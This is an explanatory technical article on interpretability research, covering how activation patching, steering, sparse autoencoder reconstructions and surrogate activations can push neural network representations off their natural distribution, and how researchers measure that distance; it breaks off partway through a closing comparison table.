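# Off-distribution test inputs and misleading geometry in probing neural network representations

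## Activations, the natural distribution and constructed test points

Interpretability research examines the numbers that a trained neural network computes between its input and its output to find out what the network has learned. Researchers have found directions among those numbers that track a concept, and curves that put the days of the week in order. Some findings come from recording the network while it processes ordinary data. Others come from test points that researchers construct, for instance by splicing together the internal states of two inputs or by adding a vector to one of them. Ordinary data may never produce such a point, so a pattern measured there can reflect how the researcher made the point and reveal little about what the network learned.

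### Activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that list on. The list at a given layer and position is called the activation, or representation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and d is large, for example 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta used in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) and several other studies.

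Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation for each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out some rescaling, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention block, Attn, moves information between token positions, and $h'_\ell$ is the activation after its output is added. The MLP block takes $h'_\ell$ as input and processes each position separately. Both blocks add their outputs to the activation rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After layer 20, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all twenty layers. A vector that a researcher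 adds at layer 10 becomes part of this sum, so it is also part of the input to every later layer.

### The region that natural activations occupy

The activations a network produces on ordinary inputs are a sample from the natural distribution. They do not fill the activation space. The usual explanation is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that high-dimensional data such as images and text lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*). The number of dimensions of that surface is the intrinsic dimension.

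*The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses pictures of simple shapes, each 64 by 64 pixels. Each picture is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but the pictures of an ellipse differ only in size, rotation and two coordinates of position, so four numbers are enough to identify any one of them. Nearly every other setting of the pixels is noise.

The activation manifold is the corresponding region for activations. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found part of such a manifold in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic language model. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model has to track how many characters have passed since the last break. For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the residual stream over many tokens. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, and within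 those six the averages formed a twisting curve on which the character count determines the position.

On a horizontal circle of radius 1 around the origin in three-dimensional space, the tangent direction at the point (1, 0, 0) is (0, 1, 0), along the circle. The normal directions are at right angles to it: outward, (1, 0, 0), and up, (0, 0, 1). In general, a k-dimensional manifold in d dimensions has k tangent directions and d − k normal ones at each point (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026, *How to track your tangent space*). A curve in the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B would have one tangent direction and 4,095 normal ones, so a step in a random direction is almost entirely normal.

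The outward and upward directions are both normal to the circle at (1, 0, 0), but the circle on the table extends only along the outward axis. On that axis, x runs from −1 to 1 around the whole circle, although it hardly varies near (1, 0, 0). Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which a cloud of points spreads most, would keep x and y and discard height. A check that measured only movement outside those main axes would detect a point lifted off the table but miss one at the circle's centre. Yet the centre is a full radius away from every point on the circle, so no single natural point is the nearest. Koulakis and Seibold define a manifold's reach as the largest distance within which that ambiguity cannot arise, and for this circle the reach is 1.

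Steps along the tangent also leave the circle, but more slowly. A step of 0.1 ends about 0.005 outside it, and a step of 1 ends about 0.41 outside.

The word "manifold" may not be literally accurate. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Robinson and colleagues that token representations do not fit the definition well. Mackey and colleagues cite Robinson's group for a looser structure, in which pieces of different dimension meet along edges. When researchers do fit a manifold to activations, they choose part of its shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reduces activations from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B to 64 dimensions and passes a smooth curve through them. The curves for weekdays and months form loops because the researchers chose a closed type of curve for them, while using an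 open type for letters and ages.

Estimates of dimension need similar care. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) estimates that language models' activations during reasoning problems lie on manifolds of about 20 to 25 dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer give reasons to distrust such figures. The common estimators use distances between neighbouring points, and they greatly underestimate the dimension when it is high. Schulte and Rügamer also prove that a layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of its data if it never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor. Yet published estimates rise through the early layers of many networks, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias. It is a safe working assumption that natural activations occupy a small part of the space, but the exact dimension and shape of that part are mostly unknown.

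### Passive and active probes

In most of the literature, a "probe" is a small classifier fitted to recorded activations to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. This kind of probe is passive because it reads activations produced by natural data and doesn't change the network. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so good accuracy means that the property can be predicted from such a sum.

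Passive probes can also mislead. A flexible classifier can succeed by memorising. Barez and colleagues describe the standard remedy, due to Hewitt and Liang, which is to fit the same classifier to randomly assigned labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Even a sound result doesn't show whether later layers use the information the probe decodes. A probe can also suggest the wrong shape. Gurnee and colleagues found that the average activations for each character count trace a curve through six dimensions, yet a linear probe for the count explained 98.5% of the variance. Taken alone, that result would suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

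An active probe builds a test point, puts it into the network and measures the response. Gurnee and colleagues also did this. They took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for that count from the model's activation, added the average for a different count and ran the remaining layers. As they varied the substituted count, the model's prediction of a line break changed. This is evidence that the model uses this part of its activations, and a passive probe could not have provided it. However, the network was now processing a vector that no text had produced.

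Three techniques supply most of the constructed test points in language model research.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, drawn from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and small coefficients, most of which end up at zero. The reconstruction is never exact, so a researcher who replaces the network's original activation with it is running an active probe.

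Activation patching copies all or part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If the second run's output then moves towards the first's, the copied values carried information that the network uses.

Steering adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a strength, to the activations while the model runs. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. The method itself does not keep the strength within the range of natural variation.

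Whether a tool is passive or active depends on how researchers use it, so the same fitted direction can be used in both ways. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues also describe, a researcher fits an ordinary linear probe, removes from each activation its component along the probe's direction, and checks whether the model performs worse. Fitting the probe is passive, but removing the component is active because it creates new points.

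### What "geometry" covers

The simplest geometric claims in this literature are about distances and angles between activations, or directions along which a concept grows stronger. Others are about the shape of a whole set of activations, such as the loops for weekdays and months. Still others describe the network's response, such as a plateau, a flat region of activation space across which the output barely changes.

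"Curvature" can describe either the set of activations or the network's response to them. The activations that represent character counts lie along a curve in activation space, which researchers can study from recorded activations alone. The function that the later layers compute can also be curved, so that the output bends as a researcher moves an activation along a straight line. Studying this curvature requires knowing how the network would respond to activations slightly different from those it produced, and most small changes to an activation move it off the manifold.

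### When a measurement misleads

In the example of the circle on the table, suppose one network computes x + 5z, where z is height, and a second computes just x. On the circle z is always 0, so the two networks give identical outputs on all natural data. Raising a test point by 0.1 increases the first network's output by 0.5 and leaves the second's unchanged. A researcher who reports that the first network is highly sensitive to height describes the function correctly. But it would be wrong to call this sensitivity part of how the network handles its data, because it never affects the output on a natural input.

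Mackey and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any smooth function and any manifold that occupies only part of the space, there is another smooth function that agrees with the first everywhere on the manifold but has very different average slopes in the normal directions. A model's behaviour on natural data therefore does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that score how much each input feature matters to a prediction, concludes from the same problem that a model's response to inputs far from its data is "extrapolation, not interpretation".

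That goes too far for trained networks. The theorem shows that such a function exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Mackey and colleagues point out that training and limited capacity constrain the network's behavior off the manifold. In their experiments, the slopes in directions normal to the manifold carried much useful information about what the model was computing. Constructed points can therefore be informative, but they are not guaranteed to be.

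An artefact is a pattern that comes from the test points or the analysis rather than from the structure researchers take it to show. Whether a measurement is an artefact therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, argue that the harm done by unnatural activations is "inherently claim dependent". Their simplest case is a change that the next layer's weights cancel. Suppose a unit adds two coordinates of the activation, and a researcher raises one by 5 and lowers the other by 5. The unit's output stays the same, so claims about that output remain safe, however unnatural the new activation is. But the change makes claims about how much each coordinate contributes to the sum on real inputs unreliable, because it alters both contributions.

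The same distinction applies to steering. If adding a vector makes a model refuse requests, a developer who wants refusals can use it whether or not the steered activations resemble natural ones. The resemblance matters a great deal, however, for the separate claim that the model ordinarily uses that direction to decide to refuse. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as an explanation of the mechanism. Unnatural points are the right ones for testing how a network behaves under deliberate tampering.

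A network's activations have a natural distribution only relative to a stated set of inputs, which researchers choose to suit their question. Gurnee and colleagues used prose that they had re-wrapped to fixed line widths. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares steered, patched and noised activations with the variation across 3,000 of the study's own trials, at the same token positions, and finds them within the natural range. Compared with activations from general web text or a narrower set of prompts, the same activations might fall more comfortably within the range or outside it.

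Grant and colleagues use an even narrower reference set. They count an activation that a researcher has altered to represent a particular class as divergent if it falls outside the natural activations of that class. An activation patched to mean "cat" is therefore off-distribution if it lands among the network's natural activations for dogs, even though the network regularly produces activations in that region.

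## How constructed test points leave the natural distribution

Some constructions give an activation an unusual length or push it in a direction along which natural activations hardly vary. Others combine values that each occur in natural data but never occur together. For most of these constructions, a short calculation shows how large the effect can be.

### Random directions

The simplest constructed test point is a natural activation plus a step:

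$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here d is a direction of length 1 and α is the length of the step. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) applied this to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 768-dimensional activations. They took steps of length up to 101, well beyond the average distance of about 82 between two real activations at the same layer.

An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point any way, so on average its squared length divides equally among the 768 axes. If natural data near x varies in only 20 dimensions, those 20 account for 20/768 of the squared length, or 2.6%. A step of length 10 then moves the activation about 1.6 along the manifold and 9.9 away from it.

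The figure of 20 comes from published estimates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* puts the peak intrinsic dimension at about 19 to 22 in six models, including GPT-2 small, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer showed that common estimators do not track the true dimension, so these figures are uncertain. But even if the true dimension were 100, only 13% of the squared length would lie along the manifold.

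Random steps also lengthen the activation. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so a step as long as the activation itself raises the norm (length) by about 41%.

Researchers can instead take the direction from data. Lee and Heimersheim tested the difference between two other real activations, which avoids directions in which natural data never varies. The step can still leave the manifold, because the data near x may not vary in that direction. They also tested steps from x towards another real activation. That direction includes a −x term, so the step removes part of the original activation while adding part of the new one.

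### Straight lines between two activations

A step from one activation $h_0$ towards another, $h_1$, traces the line

$$h(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1$$

with t running from 0 to 1. Both ends are natural, but the points between them need not be. *SphereFlow* (2026), a paper on filling in missing types of data, works out the norm along such a line when both ends have norm 1. For ends of norm r at an angle θ, the result is

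$$\|h(t)\|^2 = r^2\left[t^2 + (1-t)^2 + 2t(1-t)\cos\theta\right]$$

The norm is smallest at the midpoint, where it equals $r\sqrt{(1+\cos\theta)/2}$. This is 0.71r if the two activations are orthogonal and 0.84r if their cosine is 0.42.

The second case uses the average cosine between pairs of real activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small, which Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found to be about 0.42 in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They measured it after subtracting the SAE's decoder bias, a learned vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, so the 16% loss of norm applies to activations with this bias subtracted.

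Cosines and norms depend on the choice of origin. In the Gemma 3 activations examined in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, cosines between different trials at the same token position mostly lie between 0.997 and 1, so the midpoint of two such activations loses less than 0.1% of its norm. Cosines this high usually mean that the vectors share a large common component, which can hide differences between them. The midpoint could therefore still fall in a gap between two clusters.

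A shortened midpoint is more unusual when natural norms vary less. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) gave an early example from image generation. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 100 dimensions, vectors have a norm of about 10, and the midpoint of two random vectors has a norm of about 7, more than four standard deviations below the typical norm. In 768 dimensions, the difference is about 11 standard deviations. Activations don't follow a standard Gaussian, so these figures don't apply to them directly.

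As a remedy, the paper proposed moving along an arc that preserves the norm, but a point can have a normal norm and still be off the manifold. If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint between neighbouring days would lie 0.90 of a radius from the centre, while the midpoint between days three apart would lie only 0.22 from it. The weekday curve fitted to Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* is less regular, but a straight line between two days still cuts through its interior. Restoring the midpoint's norm would return it to the curve only if the curve were a circle centred on the origin of activation space.

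### Patching some of the coordinates

Patching a whole activation inserts a vector that some text produces, though it may not fit the rest of the text being processed. Patching only part of an activation can create a vector that no text would produce.

Grant and colleagues show this with a disc of radius r, centred at the origin, that represents the natural activations of one class. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at 1.41r from the centre, the farthest any patch can land. If both points are drawn uniformly from the disc, about 9.5% of patches land outside it. But if the natural points occupy only the circle at the disc's edge, almost every patch misses the circle, with half landing outside it and half inside. Activation manifolds are thin, so the circle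 is probably the better model.

Grant and colleagues also prove that patching between any two points of a set, on any choice of coordinates, always stays in the set if and only if the set is a Cartesian product, meaning one that contains every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it. If patching never leaves a set, the set must be a product because we can build any such combination by patching. For each coordinate, some point in the set has the value we want. We can start from one of these points and patch in the other values one at a time. Every point along the way is in the set, including the last, which has the combination we want.

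If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Convexity is needed because the four corners of an axis-aligned square are safe under patching but do not form a solid box. For any other convex shape, such as a ball or a tilted box, at least one patch leaves the set, though the theorem does not establish how many do.

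Rotating the axes does not remove the problem. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a transformation A of the activation, swaps some of the transformed coordinates and converts the result back:

$$\hat h = A^{-1}\left[(I - D)\,A\,h_{\text{trg}} + D\,A\,h_{\text{src}}\right]$$

The matrix D selects the coordinates to copy from the source activation, and the target keeps its other coordinates. Every swap stays within the natural set only if every natural value of the copied coordinates can occur with every natural value of the others. This condition often fails when variables are correlated.

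A related operation, ablation, replaces the output of a network component to delete information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares the usual replacements. Setting the output to zero can take a model well outside its normal distribution, because zero need not be a typical value. Corrupting the input with Gaussian noise can do the same. Using the component's average output, or its output on another input, keeps the model closer to normal. However, the average is not always a natural value. If activations are spread around a circle, their average is the centre, which is not on the circle.

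### Adding a mean difference or a steering vector

To turn activations of class B into activations of class A, a researcher can add the difference between the two class averages:

$$\hat h = h + (\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Adding the mean of class A minus the mean of class B to every class B activation aligns the two averages but doesn't change the shape of class B's distribution. Suppose class B varies along a horizontal line and class A along a vertical one. After the shift, class B is still horizontal and meets class A at only one point. The more the classes differ in spread, orientation or curvature, the more of the shifted points fall outside class A's distribution.

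In steering, $\hat h = h + \alpha v$, the strength α can be large. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. The same α can be a small change at one layer and a large one at another, so *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports the size of the change relative to the original activation:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\hat h - h\|}{\|h\|}$$

In that paper's experiments, which included switching a small Qwen model from English to Chinese, many effective settings had a modest ρ, while large values more often came with broken text. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering Llama models often required a vector about as long as the activation or longer, which puts ρ at 1 or above. How far steering displaces an activation therefore depends on the model and the behaviour being steered.

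Moving along a steering vector that is tangent to a curved manifold still leads off the manifold. A short step of length $s$ along the tangent ends about $\kappa s^2/2$ away from a curve with curvature $\kappa$, so the distance grows in proportion to the curvature and to the square of the step length. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested straight-line steering on synthetic manifolds with adjustable curvature. The steered points moved further from the manifold as the steering strength increased, and the method failed badly once the curvature passed about 8 in the paper's units.

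An intervention can also be effective while moving activations only a small distance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3 all left the norm between 0.91 and 1.10 times its original value, which is within the usual range of 0.90 to 1.11 for the ratio between two natural activations at the same position. The changed activations also kept a cosine above 0.99 with the originals, but this is weaker evidence that they stayed within the natural distribution, since natural pairs rarely fall below 0.997.

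### Sparse autoencoder reconstructions

A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation x with

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0$$

where b is the decoder bias, the $d_i$ are the latents' directions and the $z_i$ are their coefficients. The difference $\hat x - x$ is the reconstruction error. With a given set of active latents (those with non-zero coefficients), all possible reconstructions lie on one flat piece of activation space, so an SAE has to approximate a curved manifold with many such pieces. Anything that the active latents cannot express is missing from the reconstruction.

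Early SAEs also made reconstructions systematically too small, a fault known as shrinkage, but shrinkage does not account for the whole error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation in Gemma 2 models. The predicted errors had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activations, whereas a map that captured only shrinkage would have given a value near 1.

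Luo and colleagues compared reconstructions with real activations using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets of vectors differ in mean and covariance. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance between reconstructions and real activations was 1.99, while the distance between two samples of real activations was 0.22. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, these distances were 6.91 and 2.60. In both models, the reconstructions differed from real activations by much more than sampling error.

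A researcher with an SAE can easily change a single latent or invent a new combination of latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* explains that if each latent covers only a small patch of a curved manifold, raising one latent moves the activation off the manifold instead of along it. Invented combinations may also include latents that rarely occur together. For example, latents for Python code and French poetry might each be common, but an activation with both strongly active could be unlike any the model produces.

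Giglemiani and colleagues tested three recipes for such combinations in GPT-2 small. Each starts from the active latents of a real activation and keeps their coefficients:

- The simplest recipe replaces the latents with others chosen at random.
- A second replaces each latent with one that is active about equally often.
- The most careful recipe also controls the angles between latents. It first picks a replacement for the strongest latent, then chooses the others so that their cosines with it match those in the original activation.

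The third recipe produced points closer to the original activations than the second recipe did. The model's responses to those points were also closer to its responses to real activations, though they still differed.

### How common divergence is

Grant and colleagues measured divergence directly for three of these methods. They added mean differences at every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct, using four token positions in each of 100 texts. At layer 25 of the same model, they compared 2,000 SAE reconstructions with 2,000 natural activations. For DAS, they used 1,000 swapped activations from an existing experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. That experiment used Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap.

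Every altered activation had a natural counterpart that it was supposed to imitate, such as the original activation for an SAE reconstruction, or, for a mean-difference shift, the activation that the model produces when the substituted item is actually in the text. The researchers calculated the earth mover's distance between the altered and natural activations, which is the least average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match the other. Two samples of natural activations are also some distance apart, so the baseline was the distance between natural activations and the natural counterparts. All three methods produced distances above this baseline.

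An appendix adds other measures, including a point's distance to the nearest natural activation, its distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations, and an estimate of how dense natural activations are around it. These measure different properties, so a point can look normal on one and unusual on another.

The study supports the claim that divergence is common, but it covers only two models, and its SAE result comes from a single layer. Grant and colleagues also point out that exceeding the baseline doesn't mean a method's conclusions are wrong.

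### Surrogate activations

The constructions so far start from a real activation and change it. A surrogate activation is synthetic from the start, and researchers choose which statistics of natural activations it should share. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of surrogate. Isotropic vectors of a chosen length are a cruder starting point.

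| Surrogate | Construction | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random direction, chosen length | Only the chosen length | All structure in the data |
| Norm-matched | Random direction, with lengths drawn from a Gaussian fitted to natural norms | Mean and variance of the norms | The average activation and all preferred directions |
| Coordinate-shuffled | Each coordinate permuted separately among natural activations | The full distribution of each coordinate | Relationships between coordinates |
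| Gaussian | Draws from a Gaussian with the natural mean and covariance | The mean, variances and pairwise correlations | Clusters, curves and other structure beyond the covariance |

The surrogates generally become more realistic down the table, but a surrogate can lose properties that the one above it keeps. For example, if a coordinate is usually near zero and occasionally enormous, shuffling preserves that distribution, while a Gaussian with the same variance replaces it with a bell curve. Both preserve the average squared norm, but neither necessarily preserves how much the norm varies across activations.

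Shuffling is also a form of coordinate patching in which each coordinate can come from a different activation. Grant and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to it. With enough samples, shuffling can produce every combination of the coordinate values in the data, including ones that never occur naturally.

Even a Gaussian surrogate can fall where there is no natural data. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the matching Gaussian is densest at the centre, and about 22% of its samples lie within 0.5 of the centre, where there are no natural points. Finlayson and colleagues found that later layers of several language models respond differently to Gaussian surrogates than to natural activations. The two sets have the same mean and covariance, so neither can explain the difference.

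## Measuring how far a point lies from natural data

A researcher who has altered an activation can compare it with the original, with nearby natural activations, or with the natural distribution as a whole. These comparisons often give different results, so a claim that a test point is "close to natural" means little unless we know which comparison the researcher used.

The earlier example of a unit circle in the x-y plane makes the measures easy to compare. Moving the natural point (1, 0, 0) outward by 0.3 and up by 0.4 gives the test point (1.3, 0, 0.4).

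### Comparing a test point with the original activation

The cheapest measures need only the original activation $h$ and the altered one $\hat h$:

$$n = \frac{\|\hat h\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad c = \frac{\hat h\cdot h}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h\|}$$

These are the norm ratio $n$ and the cosine $c$. A third measure is the relative perturbation $\rho$, the ratio used earlier for steering. The first two determine the third, because $\rho^2 = n^2 + 1 - 2nc$. For the test point, $n$ is 1.36, $c$ is 0.96 and $\rho$ is 0.5.

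All three measure the size of a change. They measure displacement from natural data only if points near the original are natural and distant ones are not. Both conditions fail on the circle. Moving (1, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0) gives a cosine of −1 and a relative perturbation of 2, yet the result is a natural point. Moving it to (1, 0, 0.1) gives a cosine of 0.995 and a relative perturbation of only 0.1, but no natural point has that height.

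The example also shows that cosines depend strongly on the choice of origin. If we lift the whole circle and the test point to height 10, the distances between points stay the same. But the cosine between the test point and its original rises to 0.9997, and even opposite points of the circle have a cosine of 0.98. Language models have a similar problem. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how representations concentrate in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated content has a high cosine similarity.

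These measures are still worth reporting, and a study of route-planning networks shows how to report them. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) examined LEHD, a network that solves the travelling salesman problem by choosing one stop at a time. To test whether LEHD plans ahead, they took the route that would follow from its second-choice next stop and steered the representations of stops two to five steps along that route. LEHD's preference shifted towards the second choice, but steering the same distance in random directions had no such effect.

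To check whether the steering had merely pushed the representations somewhere unnatural, they reported these averages for the layers and stops they had steered:

| Steering strength | Norm ratio | Cosine | Relative perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.031 | 0.9873 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 1.060 | 0.9676 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 1.156 | 0.8959 | 0.495 |

The main experiment used a strength of 5, so the effect came from a change about a quarter as long as the activation. The table also includes a weaker and a stronger setting, and the original gives the spread around each average.

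It lacks a natural baseline, but another part of the paper supplies a rough one. In LEHD's decoder, representations of randomly chosen unvisited stops from different problems have average cosines of 0.37 to 0.44. A cosine of 0.97 is a small change compared with that variation. The same cosine would be far outside the usual range in the Gemma 3 activations discussed earlier, where natural pairs rarely fall below 0.997. Even in LEHD, a small change could point in a direction that natural representations never take.

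### Distance to the nearest natural points

A more direct approach is to collect a reference set S of natural activations and measure the distance from the test point to its nearest members. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) averages over the k nearest:

$$d_k(\hat h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s \in \mathrm{NN}_k(\hat h)} \|\hat h - s\|$$

It classifies a state as off-manifold if this score exceeds a chosen quantile of the scores of normal states. When scoring a reference point, researchers have to exclude the point itself, because it would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero.

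With k = 1 and a dense sample of the circle, the measure correctly gives a distance of 0.5 for the test point and 1 for the centre. It assumes no particular shape, but it does assume a dense sample. Suppose the reference set has only eight evenly spaced points, and (1, 0, 0) falls midway between two of them. The test point then scores 0.67, and the natural point (1, 0, 0) scores 0.39.

Activation manifolds may have 20 or more dimensions, so dense samples are very hard to get. Halving the typical gap between points on a 20-dimensional manifold takes about $2^{20}$, or a million, times as much data. When the gaps are large, a small step off the manifold barely changes the distance to the nearest sampled point. If a natural point's nearest neighbour is 10 away, a perpendicular step of 3 off the manifold raises that distance only to $\sqrt{10^2 + 3^2} \approx 10.4$.

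The result also depends on which distance is used. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* uses Euclidean distance by default and mentions cosine distance as an alternative in high dimensions. Cosine distance ignores length, so the point (3, 0, 0) would have a distance of zero from the circle.

### Mahalanobis distance

If natural activations vary a great deal along one axis and very little along another, a step of length 1 is more unusual along the second. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by using the mean μ and covariance Σ of the natural data:

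$$d_M(\hat h) = \sqrt{(\hat h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\hat h - \mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance from the mean after rescaling the data to have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. It works best when the data form a single elliptical cloud.

The formula fails for a perfectly flat circle, because the height has zero variance and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Suppose instead that natural heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The test point then has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.40, while 95% of natural points have distances below 2.42, so the measure flags the test point. But the circle's centre has a distance of zero because it is the mean of the natural points. This is lower than the distance of any natural point, even though the centre lies at least a full radius from all of them.

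A low score can be suspicious even when the data are Gaussian. As the calculation for straight lines showed, the midpoint of two natural points is then unusually close to the mean, so a cutoff that flags only large distances would miss it.

High-dimensional covariances are also hard to estimate, so *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reduces activations to their main PCA axes before computing the distance. It counts a steered activation as in-distribution if its distance from the activations that show the target behaviour is below the 95th percentile. The reduction makes the estimate more stable, but the measure can no longer detect movement along the discarded axes. If we keep only x and y in the example, the point (1, 0, 5) has the same score as a natural point.

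### Distance from a locally fitted surface

Instead of describing the whole distribution, researchers can fit a small flat surface to the natural points in one neighbourhood. Grant and colleagues take the k nearest neighbours of a reference point $x_i$ and use PCA to find the directions that explain at least 95% of their variance. If $P_i$ projects onto those directions, the local-PCA residual is the part of the displacement that they cannot explain:

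$$D_i(\hat h) = \|(I - P_i)(\hat h - x_i)\|$$

At (1, 0, 0) the only tangent direction runs along the circle, so the test point's residual is the full 0.5. The centre's residual is 1, so this measure works better than Mahalanobis distance for curved data.

The result depends on which reference point we use. Grant and colleagues say the measure uses the nearest one, but their formula takes the smallest residual over all reference points. On the circle, these two choices give very different results. Any point in the plane outside the circle lies on a tangent line to it, so the formula gives both (3, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 0) a residual of zero. The test point's residual falls to 0.4 because only its height still contributes.

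The residual also drops to 0.4 if the neighbourhood is too large. When the neighbours extend more than about 50 degrees to each side of (1, 0, 0), the circle's curvature accounts for over 5% of their variance, so the 95% rule keeps the outward direction as though it were tangent.

Grant and colleagues also measure how closely a weighted sum of a point's neighbours can reproduce that point when the weights add up to 1. The weights can be negative, so any three points on the circle can reproduce every point in the circle's plane, including the centre. The method's small penalty on the weights makes the match slightly inexact.

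### Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error

SAE training typically minimises the squared length of the reconstruction error, $\|x - \hat x\|^2$ (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). An SAE that reconstructs natural activations well may reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error can be a sign that $x$ lies far from natural data.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) adds a second warning sign, the number of active latents. The SAE may reconstruct an unusual input poorly, or only by combining many latents. The paper's score uses both signs and accounts for how often each latent is active on training data.

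Reconstruction error and the number of active latents can both miss the hole in the circle. For example, an SAE whose four latents point along the positive and negative x and y axes reconstructs every natural point exactly, using one or two latents. It reconstructs the test point as (1.3, 0, 0), with an error of 0.4. The centre has zero error and uses no latents, so by both measures it is at least as ordinary as any natural point.

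An SAE's reconstruction error can also miss unnatural test points that researchers build from its own latents. The SAE can often reconstruct such a point well because the point is already a sum of the SAE's directions. A different SAE, or another kind of measure, gives a more independent check.

### Density under a model of activations

A density model estimates how likely each region of activation space is. The simplest version places a small Gaussian bump on every natural activation and adds the bumps up:

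$$\hat p(v) = \frac{1}{n b^D}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\|v - x_i\|^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

Here D is the number of dimensions and b, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps. Grant and colleagues include this estimate among their measures. On the circle, any bandwidth above about 0.61 makes the centre appear more likely than the circle itself. High-dimensional data lead to larger bandwidths. For 2,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions, Silverman's rule, a common way to set the bandwidth, gives a value more than 99% of the data's standard deviation.

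Neural networks can learn more detailed models of natural activations. Luo and colleagues trained diffusion models on a billion residual stream activations from Llama models reading web text. Training mixes an activation $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, and the diffusion model learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$ from the mixture. A large prediction error might mean that the activation is unusual. Luo and colleagues suggest this use but did not test it.

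The diffusion models' best generated activations had a Fréchet distance from real ones of 0.53 for the smaller Llama model and 5.93 for the larger. Both distances are lower than those for SAE reconstructions but well above the distance between two samples of real activations.

Such a score also depends on the diffusion model's training data. Luo and colleagues left out the token that marks the beginning of a text, so its activation could be scored as unusual even though the language model produces it all the time. The diffusion models also treat each token position separately, so the score doesn't measure whether an activation fits the surrounding text.

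Even a perfect density model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the most likely point may not be typical of the data. A Gaussian is densest at its mean, but in hundreds of dimensions almost no samples fall near the mean.

The table gives the example's results for the test point, the centre and a point far outside the circle but in its plane. The Mahalanobis row includes the small variation in height, and the other rows use a flat, densely sampled circle.

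| Measure | (1.3, 0, 0.4) | Centre | (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio to (1, 0, 0) | 1.36 | 0 | 3 |
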